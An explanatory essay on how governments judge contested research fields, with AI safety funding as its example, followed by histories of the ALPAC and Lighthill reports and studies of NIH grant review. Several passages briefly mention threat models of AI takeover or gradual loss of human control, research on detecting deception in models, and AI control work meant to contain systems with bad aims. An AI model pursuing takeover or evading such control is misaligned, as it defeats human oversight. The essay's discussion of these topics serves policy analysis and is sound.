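# Can governments judge uncertain research fields? Official assessment, DARPA-style challenges and the case of AI safety

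## What does it mean for a government to judge an uncertain research field?

An official technical assessment is a judgement of how promising a research field or project is, which a government makes or commissions to guide its funding or policy. Governments have had to assess fields such as fusion power, cancer treatment and supersonic aircraft. In a settled field, officials can rely on standards that the experts share. A civil servant who cannot follow a paper on metal fatigue in bridges can find five engineers who can, and they will mostly agree on whether the work is sound. In a contested field, the experts disagree about which work is good, or about whether anyone can reach the goal. AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, is contested in this sense, and the British and US governments now both fund it.

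### Three judgements

Research funding involves judging whether a field deserves public money, which of its projects should receive the money, and whether a finished project succeeded. People often confuse these questions, but a government can get one right and another badly wrong.

To decide whether a field deserves money, a government has to compare it with fields that may have nothing in common with it except government support. Weinberg (1964) described this difficulty in *Criteria for scientific choice*. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which itself used a lot of public money. He distinguished the choice between fields, such as high-energy physics and oceanography, from the choice between universities, government laboratories and industry as places to do the work. To compare fields, he proposed internal and external criteria. The internal criteria are whether the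 field is ripe for work and whether its researchers are competent. The external criteria are its value to technology, to neighbouring sciences and to society. Specialists are best placed to judge a field by the internal criteria, but they seldom report that their own field is a poor use of money.

Choosing projects within a field is easier in one respect than judging the field itself, because reviewers compare similar proposals and only need to rank them. But reviewers can rank proposals even in a field that deserves no funding. A panel of astrologers could score astrology proposals in good faith and might agree closely on the order. Agreement among reviewers about projects is therefore weak evidence that the field is worth funding.

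An evaluator can judge a finished project by whether the team met the targets in its contract or by whether anyone is better off for the work, and the answers often differ. A failure does not prove that the funder chose badly, because a funder who backs projects with a one-in-twenty chance of a very large benefit should expect nineteen in twenty to fail.

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between a theory's success so far and its worthiness of pursuit. Lichtenstein, in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues from cases in sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology that scientists who back rival research programmes often largely agree about which theory explains most today, but disagree about which will do best later or which addresses the most significant data or questions. On that account, two reviewers could accept every result a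 field has published and still vote for different projects. An official who asks them only what the evidence supports so far will miss the disagreement that matters for funding.

### Four ways of judging

One method is the commissioned report, in which a minister or agency asks an eminent scientist or a committee to survey a field and advise on its prospects. The advice usually concerns whether the field should get more money, less or none.

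Peer-review panels judge individual projects. Researchers read and score proposals, and the agency funds as many of the better ones as its budget allows. This method assumes that the field has its own standards for reviewers to apply.

A programme manager is a single official, usually on a short appointment, who designs a programme, chooses its projects and can end them early. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, made this method famous, and its imitators follow the "ARPA model". The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which relies mostly on peer review, recently recruited a DARPA veteran, Adam Russell, to direct X-Labs, its $1.5 billion initiative for large research bets. Ruiz (2026) interviewed him in *A New Model for Science Funding*.

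Staged competitions admit many entrants, test them in rounds and drop some after each round. Prize challenges are similar, but they pay whoever demonstrates a result, so the government only has to judge the result, not the plan. Britain's autumn 2026 Budget included £15 million for an AI Challenge Prize with an initial focus on healthcare, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association.

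### No agreed standard of good work

Writers on AI safety often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who used "paradigm" for the framework shared by scientists in a mature field. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by a group that studies the theory of goal-directed agents, takes the term to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though they do agree on a cluster of problems that a paradigm would have to address.

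*A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", using a dictionary definition under which scientists lack a consensus even about the nature of their subject matter. It concludes that there is no universally accepted description of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Some researchers prefer the term "non-paradigmatic" because they think the field may never converge. If researchers at least share a list of problems, an official deciding on funding can check whether a proposal addresses one of them. Without such a list, the result of even that basic check depends on whom the official consults.

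AI safety researchers disagree even about what the danger is. *AI Safety is Challenging*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, contrasts researchers who think a takeover by AI systems is more likely with others who expect people to lose control gradually. Someone in the first group might want funding for work on detecting deception in models, while someone in the second might prefer research on how companies and governments hand decisions over to machines. Each could consider the other's project competent but irrelevant.

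For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts broad strategic questions. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected and concluded that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews are too few to show what share of the field holds each view, but they suggest that an official who reads a few prominent authors will overestimate how much the field agrees.

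Mature sciences have disputes of this kind too. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn listed five standards that scientists share when they judge a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists can reasonably differ over how a standard applies to a particular case, and that the standards can conflict, as when one theory is more accurate and its rival has broader scope. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. A reviewer in the 1550s who rejected it for lack of accuracy would have applied a sound standard. Further evidence eventually settled that dispute, but fields differ greatly in how soon such evidence comes.

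### Quick feedback and slow feedback

In chess programming, feedback comes almost at once. A programmer can test an idea by having the new version of a program play the old one and counting the points. Under the Elo system, the usual rating scale in chess, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game. An improvement of 10 rating points therefore gives an expected score of about 51.4 per cent. No expert could see so small a gain by watching a few games, but over ten thousand games the standard error of the average score is at most about half a percentage point, which is small enough to detect the gain. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes in this way on donated computers. They need not agree on a theory of good chess, because they can judge each change by its results.

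The results are also *legible*, meaning that a competent outsider can read them without having to trust the field's insiders. An official who knows nothing about search algorithms can still see which program won. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, applies the word to problems in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a safety problem more legible the more obvious or understandable it is to company leaders and policymakers. Research on a legible problem can still be illegible. Most people understand what it would mean to lose control of a powerful machine, but few can tell whether a given theorem about artificial agents makes that less likely.

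When a field has no ready-made contest like chess, researchers often build a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain a thousand photographs to label and award a point for each correct label. Researchers can use the scores to compare methods and track progress. The scores are more useful the more closely the tasks resemble what people care about. In chess the resemblance is complete, since winning games is the aim.

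Researchers who develop methods to keep far more capable future AI systems from acting against their operators can test those methods only on today's systems, and they disagree about how much such tests reveal. Optimists think that what works on today's systems will largely carry over to stronger ones. If so, alignment is an ordinary experimental science, and its disputes should fade as results come in. The most pessimistic researchers think that success on a weaker system gives almost no information about a stronger one. Some researchers also fear that failure in the first real trial would be disastrous.

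So evaluators may not learn whether the project succeeded until years after the money is spent, if ever. If no disaster happens, they will struggle to tell whether the research prevented it or the danger was never there. Vaccine researchers face a similar problem, but they can compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people. There may be no comparison group for a single disaster that did not occur.

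### When a few projects produce most of the value

A third difficulty would remain even if every project were assessed promptly and accurately. In many kinds of research, a few projects produce most of the value. Suppose a government funds 100 projects at £1 million each. Ninety-seven produce nothing, two are worth £10 million each and one is worth £300 million. The programme has more than tripled its money, but an auditor who examines ten projects at random has about a 73 per cent chance of seeing only failures. If a cautious panel had rejected the one large success and accepted the other 99 projects, the programme would have returned £20 million on the £99 million it spent.

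The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds wherever returns are this uneven. In such cases, the share of projects that succeed is a poor measure of whether the programme was worthwhile, and wrongly rejecting one project can lose more value than wrongly accepting fifty. This is awkward for a finance ministry, because fifty visible failures attract more criticism than one rejected proposal that nobody hears of again.

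### What AI safety research includes

Researchers dispute the boundaries of AI safety as well as its contents. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition that covers any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It opposes defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems or treating it as a branch of safety engineering. A ministry that adopts either of these narrower definitions limits who may apply. Someone studying faults in a medical system already in use would struggle to qualify under the first, and a philosopher would struggle to qualify under the second.

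Adversarial robustness, the attempt to make a model withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave, is one of the more measurable areas of AI safety research. A tester can send a model a thousand such inputs, count how many succeed, and repeat the test after the developers make changes. People may disagree about whether those were the right inputs, but they can all see how many succeeded.

The most conceptual AI safety research produces arguments. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists, among many others, the question of whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. Dai thinks incompetence there could lead to catastrophic errors if people come to rely on such systems to do safety research. He offers no measure of progress on this question, and it is hard to think of one that would satisfy a sceptic. A reader has to follow the reasoning and decide whether it holds. Dai doubts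 that even the greatest plausible effort would make all the problems on his list legible to the people who matter.

This conceptual work goes back to the field's early years. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI could threaten humanity's survival, describes a period in which writers modelled AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, and derived the dangers from that model. The two main figures in its account of the period are Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. They began before deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, became widespread, so there was little to run experiments on. Much of the field's vocabulary dates from those years, and an official who reads it in a grant proposal today may not be able to tell which terms refer to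 something anyone has measured.

### Why finance ministries and science agencies now have to decide

Britain's Treasury faced this question in the autumn of 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The pressure to act came partly from security incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in such incidents during testing. It also reports that two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

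The Treasury had to weigh the institute's funding against other spending, not choose between theories of alignment. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for a cyber defence scheme and £70 million for a centre to find software vulnerabilities. This is an example of Weinberg's problem of comparing unlike fields. Outside bodies had offered their own answers, and techUK welcomed the institute's funding, which it had asked for in its Budget submission. techUK's praise for the institute's technical expertise may be deserved, but techUK represents an industry with an interest in the result.

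In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told DARPA to launch a programme with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The reason was that technologists often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. In a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, the plan warned that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

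DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) describes the programme that followed. It covers adversarial robustness, interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and AI control, which looks for ways to keep a system from doing damage even if its aims are bad. DARPA hopes to reduce the technical risk enough that the leading AI companies will invest in this research themselves. A US Department of War statement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, put AI Forge at $40 million and listed it among the department's joint interests with the NSF. By comparison, the NSF's *Super Intelligence* page puts the agency's spending on all AI research at over $700 million a year.

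The Action Plan named the three areas before DARPA had designed the programme. Researchers can study all three through experiments on working systems. Questions like the one about philosophical competence fall outside them, so the White House had already partly decided which kinds of safety research the programme would cover.

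## How well have official reports judged contested fields?

A commissioned report on a contested field usually describes what the field can do now, forecasts what it will be able to do, and advises the government on funding. Anyone can check the description immediately by measurement, but must wait for events to check the forecast. The advice can be poor even when the description and forecast are right, because it also depends on what success would be worth and how else the government could spend the money.

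Two of the best-known examples in computing are an American report of 1966 on machine translation and a British report of 1973 on artificial intelligence. Both reports expressed scepticism, and both fields lost funding and standing afterwards. Some of the reports' statements have held up much better than others, so neither report can be dismissed as a blunder just because anyone with a phone can now get a passable translation in seconds.

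### Machine translation: the ALPAC report

By October 1963, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the NSF had funded research on machine translation for about a decade. That month the NSF's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. The academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 and set out its conclusions in *Language and Machines* (1966). The chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, remarked in his covering letter that people held strong and often conflicting opinions about the field's promise.

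Pierce's colleagues included linguists, a psychologist and a researcher in artificial intelligence. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation. They had since stopped, disillusioned with the field's progress, according to *ALPAC*, a short history of the report (Hutchins, 1996). Active machine translation researchers gave evidence, but none sat on the committee. This excluded people who stood to gain from a favourable verdict, but the members who knew the work best had already given up on it.

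The committee first decided what could justify the spending. An agency might support research because it was intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's work, or because it promised to save money or meet a practical need soon. ALPAC decided that the agencies had funded machine translation mostly for the second reason, and judged it on that basis. This choice strongly influenced the verdict, since the committee also believed that the research had taught linguists a great deal.

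The committee then asked whether the government needed more translation. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, whose Washington office had no requests for full-time translators. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation. Studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising such a small and depressed trade.

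This argument is weaker than it looks. ALPAC put research spending over the previous ten years at about $20 million. If machines had halved the government's translation bill, they would have saved $6.5 million a year and repaid that sum in about three years. So the committee's case also depended on machines being unlikely to work, but the committee gave no probability of success. If the savings had lasted twenty years, then, ignoring interest, another $20 million would have been worth spending at any chance of success above about 15 per cent.

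Cheap translation would also have created new demand. ALPAC knew that requests to one subsidised programme were five times what it could supply, but did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, reasoning that people always want more of anything free. Today people use free machine translation for menus, web pages and messages that nobody would have paid a translator to read. The committee had measured demand at the price of human labour, which is a poor guide to demand when the price is close to zero.

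Its evidence on the machines themselves was stronger. In 1962, after eight years of work, a Georgetown University project tried to produce useful translations but needed people to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. Corrected output from a similar Air Force system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators.

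The American Institutes for Research had tested how well readers understood Russian documents in human translation and in the Air Force system's output, both corrected and uncorrected. In physics, readers of the uncorrected output were 21 per cent slower and 10 per cent less accurate than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Correction narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 per cent in physics, but only from 25 to 23 per cent in the earth sciences.

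The committee also counted the cost of readers' time. Uncorrected machine output saves most of a translator's fee once per document, but every reader takes longer to read it. If the saving is S and the extra time costs e per reader, human translation is cheaper overall once more than S/e people read the document. Hutchins reports that ALPAC put this number at 20, assuming that machine output took twice as long to read.

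ALPAC's use of sample translations was less careful. One program printed every candidate meaning of an ambiguous word, so a list of seeds used in space experiments included "onion/bow". The committee invited readers to compare such passages with sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, which it said were more readable. It acknowledged that the 1954 text was simple or selected, but Hutchins thinks the comparison may still have been a major flaw. The 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while nobody had updated the later systems' dictionaries for the articles they had to translate. The committee also did not mention that two of the four later systems were experimental prototypes.

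ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It admitted that a sudden advance was possible but thought it very unlikely. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed that the existing systems were useless without correction. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible one day, but thought nobody could predict how soon researchers would gain the knowledge it required. The committee quoted him at length, and limited its own forecast to the immediate and predictable future.

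Its funding advice was more generous than its reputation suggests. It recommended work on aids for human translators, and described a test at a West German military translation agency in Mannheim. Translators with ordinary reference works took 66 per cent longer, on average, than those with a computer-made glossary of the text's technical terms, who also made a third fewer errors. Only four translators took part, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference was large. The committee also wanted the government to support the study of language with computers, known as computational linguistics, as a science, whether or not it improved translation.

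Before publication, people at the academy worried that officials would read the report in isolation and stop funding computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres, and the academy printed it at the front of the report.

Most readers seem to have remembered only the report's negative findings. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on it, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. A later history, *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001), describes research turning towards systems that needed human help and towards tools for translators,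 much as the committee had advised.

ALPAC cannot have caused the whole decline. Hutchins points out that government-funded projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at Texas until 1975. He also corrects the often-repeated figure of $20 million for American research on machine translation, estimating that it received closer to $12 million or $13 million. The higher figure included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, over $1.3 million for linguistic research that had little to do with machine translation, and large military grants that had partly paid for computer equipment.

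Hutchins thinks the committee was right to doubt the existing systems and to recommend translators' aids and basic research. He mainly criticizes it for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies, chiefly for translation from Russian, and ignoring those of commerce and industry. Research continued to progress in Europe and Japan. In his view, the report reinforced an insular attitude that damaged American work on other languages for two decades.

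### Artificial intelligence: the Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for research on artificial intelligence. Edinburgh had become a centre for the subject in the 1960s. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes how Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, became director of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. Researchers there wanted the council to buy an expensive American computer, the PDP-10, because most US groups used one.

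The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, had made his name in fluid dynamics. The council published his survey with four replies, and the collection is online as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill called the survey a lay person's "highly personal view", formed after two months of reading and discussion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he had worked 39 full days and charged £491.40.

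ALPAC had paid for surveys and run experiments, whereas Lighthill relied on reading, letters and conversation. He thanked some fifty people by name. John McCarthy, a leading American researcher in the field who was on the list, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. In his reply to the report, Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted McCarthy or other leading Americans, and had listed them only because he had read their work. Michie estimated that the American research effort was at least twenty times the British one.

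Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or plan factory assembly. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was what he called a "bridge" between the two. He identified it with building robots, though it also included programs that played chess or solved puzzles. He thought A and C had clear aims and respectable results. He thought B had failed at its own aims and at linking the other two, so he saw little reason to treat artificial intelligence as a single field.

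Lighthill compared work in category A with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same period. A British company had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators had demanded evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million before they certified it. Speech recognition worked only with tiny vocabularies, and handwriting recognition seemed to him completely out of reach. For machine translation he cited the National Academy's "careful review" of 1966, the ALPAC report, and he thought nothing since had undermined its conclusion. Because Lighthill used ALPAC's verdict as evidence for his own, an official who counted the two reports as independent warnings would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

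Lighthill's main theoretical argument concerned what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has to choose among ten options at every step. Looking six steps ahead means examining a million sequences, and looking nine steps ahead means a billion. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore search only three steps further. Researchers avoided some of this search with heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first. Lighthill objected that people had to supply these rules from their own knowledge of each problem. The best chess programs of the day used such rules and played at the level of an English county club player.

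Lighthill knew of one result that had revived optimism. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program that could discuss a simulated table-top of coloured blocks in ordinary English and move them on request. Lighthill admired the thesis, but noted that the program needed a large computer even for this tiny world and that conversation was slow. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to much wider subjects.

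He then looked 25 years ahead. He expected categories A and C to make good progress wherever researchers worked closely with engineers, psychologists or biologists. He expected category B to lose prestige and then funding, and the field to split apart. He declined to speculate beyond 2000 or to base any current decision on such speculation. He made no costed recommendations, and removed his comments on particular British projects from the published version.

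The replies show how much Lighthill's verdict depended on how he had divided the subject. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought the B in category B should stand for "basic". Its aim, he wrote, was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were economical or used by brains. He credited this research with list-processing programming languages, which researchers in the other two categories also used. He agreed that exhaustive search was hopeless, which researchers had known for years. But he called Lighthill's doubts about heuristics almost "an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how much heuristics could achieve.

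Sutherland thought much British basic research was about seven years behind the best American laboratories, and that spending £1 million on it at once would be a waste. He suggested instead sending young researchers to the United States and giving generous support for five to seven years to any individual in Britain capable of real contributions. He and Lighthill were largely looking at the same programs but disagreed about what they might lead to. This fits Lichtenstein's distinction between what a research programme has achieved and whether it is worth pursuing.

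Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He disputed Sutherland's claims about what AI research had invented, and recalled meeting one of its supposedly recent insights about language sixteen years earlier. But he pointed out that at least one general principle of the kind Lighthill doubted existed. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had proved that a certain search method will find a shortest route if it never overestimates the remaining distance. Needham thought "artificial intelligence" was too vague a label for any funding policy, and warned against both cutting off everything that carried it and giving it privileged access to money.

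The other two replies came from Edinburgh. Christopher Longuet-Higgins agreed with much of Lighthill's criticism, but thought the research was valuable mainly because it forced psychologists to state theories of thought precisely enough to run on a computer. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test ideas in aerodynamics. The science of aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of bird flight, and he thought Lighthill had mistaken the test equipment for the theory. Michie wanted the council to buy the PDP-10, so he had a direct interest in the outcome, but an assessor who excluded everyone with a stake in the subject would have had few people left who understood it.

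Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and that this belief lay behind his criticism of category B. Agar also found that the council had given the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. Weinberg had proposed both internal and external criteria for comparing fields, but Lighthill mainly asked what artificial intelligence contributed to neighbouring fields. Category B, which was defined as a bridge, was bound to do badly on that test if its neighbours made little use of it.

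According to an introduction to its online edition, the *Lighthill Report* caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Williams (2024) describes lean years at Edinburgh, where the university's Department of Artificial Intelligence had shrunk to four academic staff by 1979. The next large initiative followed a review meeting in September 1982, which led to the inclusion of "intelligent knowledge-based systems" in the Alvey Programme, a government computing research programme.

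Lighthill, however, claimed in a 1982 letter quoted by Agar that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by letting the university reorganise the work and move Michie to the sidelines. It is hard to say how much of the decline Lighthill caused, because Edinburgh had other troubles. Longuet-Higgins left in 1974, and other departments with heavy teaching loads resented the group's publicity and its freedom to concentrate on research. In October 1982 Needham, who had supported Lighthill, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research for the council's successor and advised a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

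### Scoring the two reports

| Report | Description of the present | Forecast | Funding advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC on machine translation | Mostly accurate and based on tests, with an inflated spending total | Right about the near future, silent about the long term | Good on translators' aids and linguistics, too narrow on the need for translation |
| Lighthill on artificial intelligence | Accurate on what programs could do, doubtful on the aims of basic research | Right about general-purpose programs up to 2000, too gloomy about handwriting | Not costed, and harsh on basic research by implication |

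ALPAC's description has held up better than Lighthill's because so much of it came from measurement. Critics of its conclusion could repeat the reading tests. Lighthill could be equally definite about the strength of chess programs, but he also reported that most researchers felt a pronounced disappointment with their field. Sutherland replied that a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression, and Lighthill had no survey to settle the matter. Descriptions of a contested field are reliable when they concern what its systems do, but much less reliable when they concern its researchers' morale or the coherence of their aims.

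Lighthill's forecasts did better than one might expect. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, just within Lighthill's 25 years. It used very fast search and an evaluation function that drew heavily on human expertise, which was close to his account of how chess programs improved. He was wrong about handwriting, since banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques before the end of the 1990s.

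These successes are weaker evidence of expert judgement than they seem. Researchers in both fields had promised too much, and someone who knew nothing about computers could have scored well by predicting that every ambitious new technology would take longer than its inventors claimed. To show foresight, an assessor would have to distinguish fields that would eventually succeed from those that never would. ALPAC did not attempt this for machine translation, and Lighthill expressly refused to look beyond 2000. His belief that programs succeed only when people build in detailed knowledge of the problem fitted the evidence of 1972 but does not fit today's language models, which acquire most of their knowledge from text and can translate, write programs and hold a conversation.

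Neither Lighthill nor ALPAC had an accepted theory for calculating how soon success might come. The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact, but it rules out only exhaustive search, and Lighthill had no way to calculate how much search a better method might avoid. In machine translation, Yngve believed that a computer would have to "understand" a text before it could translate it adequately, and nobody knew how much knowledge that would take. The experts who advised ALPAC could only compare opinions and past failures, without the agreed calculations that bridge engineers can check.

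Most of the damage came from concluding that governments should stop funding research because it would not work soon. That does not follow, because work that matures in thirty years needs people who learn the subject well before then. Sutherland warned that without basic research Britain would have nowhere to train them. American speech and language research did recover, partly through shared tests, but only after long neglect. ALPAC at least separated its forecast from its funding advice, dismissing machine translation but recommending money for linguistics in the same report, though many readers did not make that distinction.

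Lighthill's forecast was also harder to separate from his advice. He predicted that category B would lose prestige and then money, and his report went to the council that controlled much of the money in Britain. If the council believed him, the prediction would come true there whatever the quality of the research. American laboratories were a better test because the council did not fund them. They had not produced a general-purpose intelligence by 2000, which supports his forecast about the technology but does not show that Britain was right to let its own groups shrink.

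### Famous reports are a biased sample

People remember these two reports because funding fell after them and the fields later revived. Hutchins notes that a 1984 computational linguistics conference held a panel on when the next ALPAC report was due. If a committee correctly dismissed a field and the field then disappeared, no researchers would be left in it to discuss the report. People also have little reason to remember a report that recommended steady funding for a field that then made steady progress. Conclusions drawn from famous cases therefore tend to exaggerate how often official sceptics are wrong and how much harm they do.

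In 1972, the year Lighthill completed his survey, a long-range panel of the Science Research Council's computing committee also considered machine intelligence. As Michie pointed out in his reply to Lighthill, the panel consisted of computer professionals and recommended special encouragement for the field. Longuet-Higgins thought the panel's reasoning poor. The council therefore had a favourable assessment as well as Lighthill's better-known unfavourable one, covering much the same research.

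Two cases, both in computing and both negative, cannot provide an error rate for official assessment. A fairer test would score every assessment that one agency commissioned over some period, including the forgotten ones, by rules fixed in advance. It would also record what happened to similar fields that nobody reviewed, since research funding rises and falls even without a report.

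## Can expert reviewers predict which projects will succeed?

Grant review scores are a fairer test of expert judgement than famous reports, because agencies score thousands of proposals a year on a fixed scale and keep the scores even for forgotten projects. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH reviewers have an easier task than an AI safety panel would, because biomedical scientists share more methods and standards than AI safety researchers do.

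At the NIH, up to three scientists read each application and give it a preliminary score. Their committee usually drops the weakest 40 to 50 per cent without discussion, debates the others and scores them again. The agency turns the average score into a percentile, where zero is best, and funds applications in that order until the money runs out. By 2016 the cut-off was rarely beyond the 20th percentile, and at some of the NIH's institutes it was close to the 10th.

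### Do better scores lead to better results?

In 2015 two economists published a test of these scores in *Science*, using 137,215 grants that the NIH had awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and any patents that drew on the work. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year. They also adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, degrees and institution, to find out whether reviewers learned anything from a proposal that an official could not learn from a CV.

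Reviewers' scores helped predict success even among applicants with similar records. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. Without adjusting for applicants' records, the gap in citations was about 20 per cent, so most of it remained after the adjustment. The gap was wider for the most successful work, with the same difference in score associated with 22 per cent fewer papers in the top 0.1 per cent by citations. If a few projects produce most of the value, identifying them matters more than predicting average output.

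In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall objected in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* that many of these grants had scores too poor to win money today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and found that scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity within that group. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

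Both analyses can be right, because an effect can be real on average and still help little in a single decision. In the data that Fang and his colleagues used, a proposal at the 5th percentile received about 96 more citations on average than one at the 15th. But the standard deviation across all the grants in the original study was 574 citations. An official choosing between two good proposals should prefer the one with the better score, but will often be wrong.

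Reviewers did somewhat better at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence, suggests that panels can identify the top 2 per cent and the poor performers, but can barely rank those in between, where the funding cut-off usually falls. The review also suggests that eminent scientists may attract both high scores and citations simply because they are eminent, which would explain the panels' success at the top.

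The scores look more predictive than they were, for two reasons. First, citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH's funding cut-off became stricter, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Fang and his colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award. Second, better-scored grants tended to receive more money. In another NIH dataset, the number of highly cited papers per million dollars was no higher for better-scored grants.

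### Do reviewers agree with one another?

Reviewers who disagree about a proposal cannot all be predicting its results accurately. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review procedure and collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers on 25 applications. They found that reviewers did not agree about the quality of the same application. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, individual reviewers scored consistently but differed in how much they marked a proposal down for its weaknesses.

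The NIH relies on discussion to correct such differences. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a presentation of related results, measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The members of a panel had persuaded one another, but another panel given the same applications would have reached different conclusions, so agreement within a single panel was a poor guide to the reliability of its verdict.

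Averaging more reviewers' scores helps if the differences between reviewers are random. If a single reviewer's reliability is r, the average of n reviewers has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.084, the unrounded figure for individual reviewers, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of about 0.22. To reach 0.8, the usual threshold for a reliable measure, an agency would need about 44 reviewers per application.

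Pier's experiment was small, and reviewers find it harder to agree on a ranking when applications are similar in quality. But a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, also found low agreement. The NIH had funded half of those applications and rejected the other half, so their quality probably varied more than in Pier's experiment.

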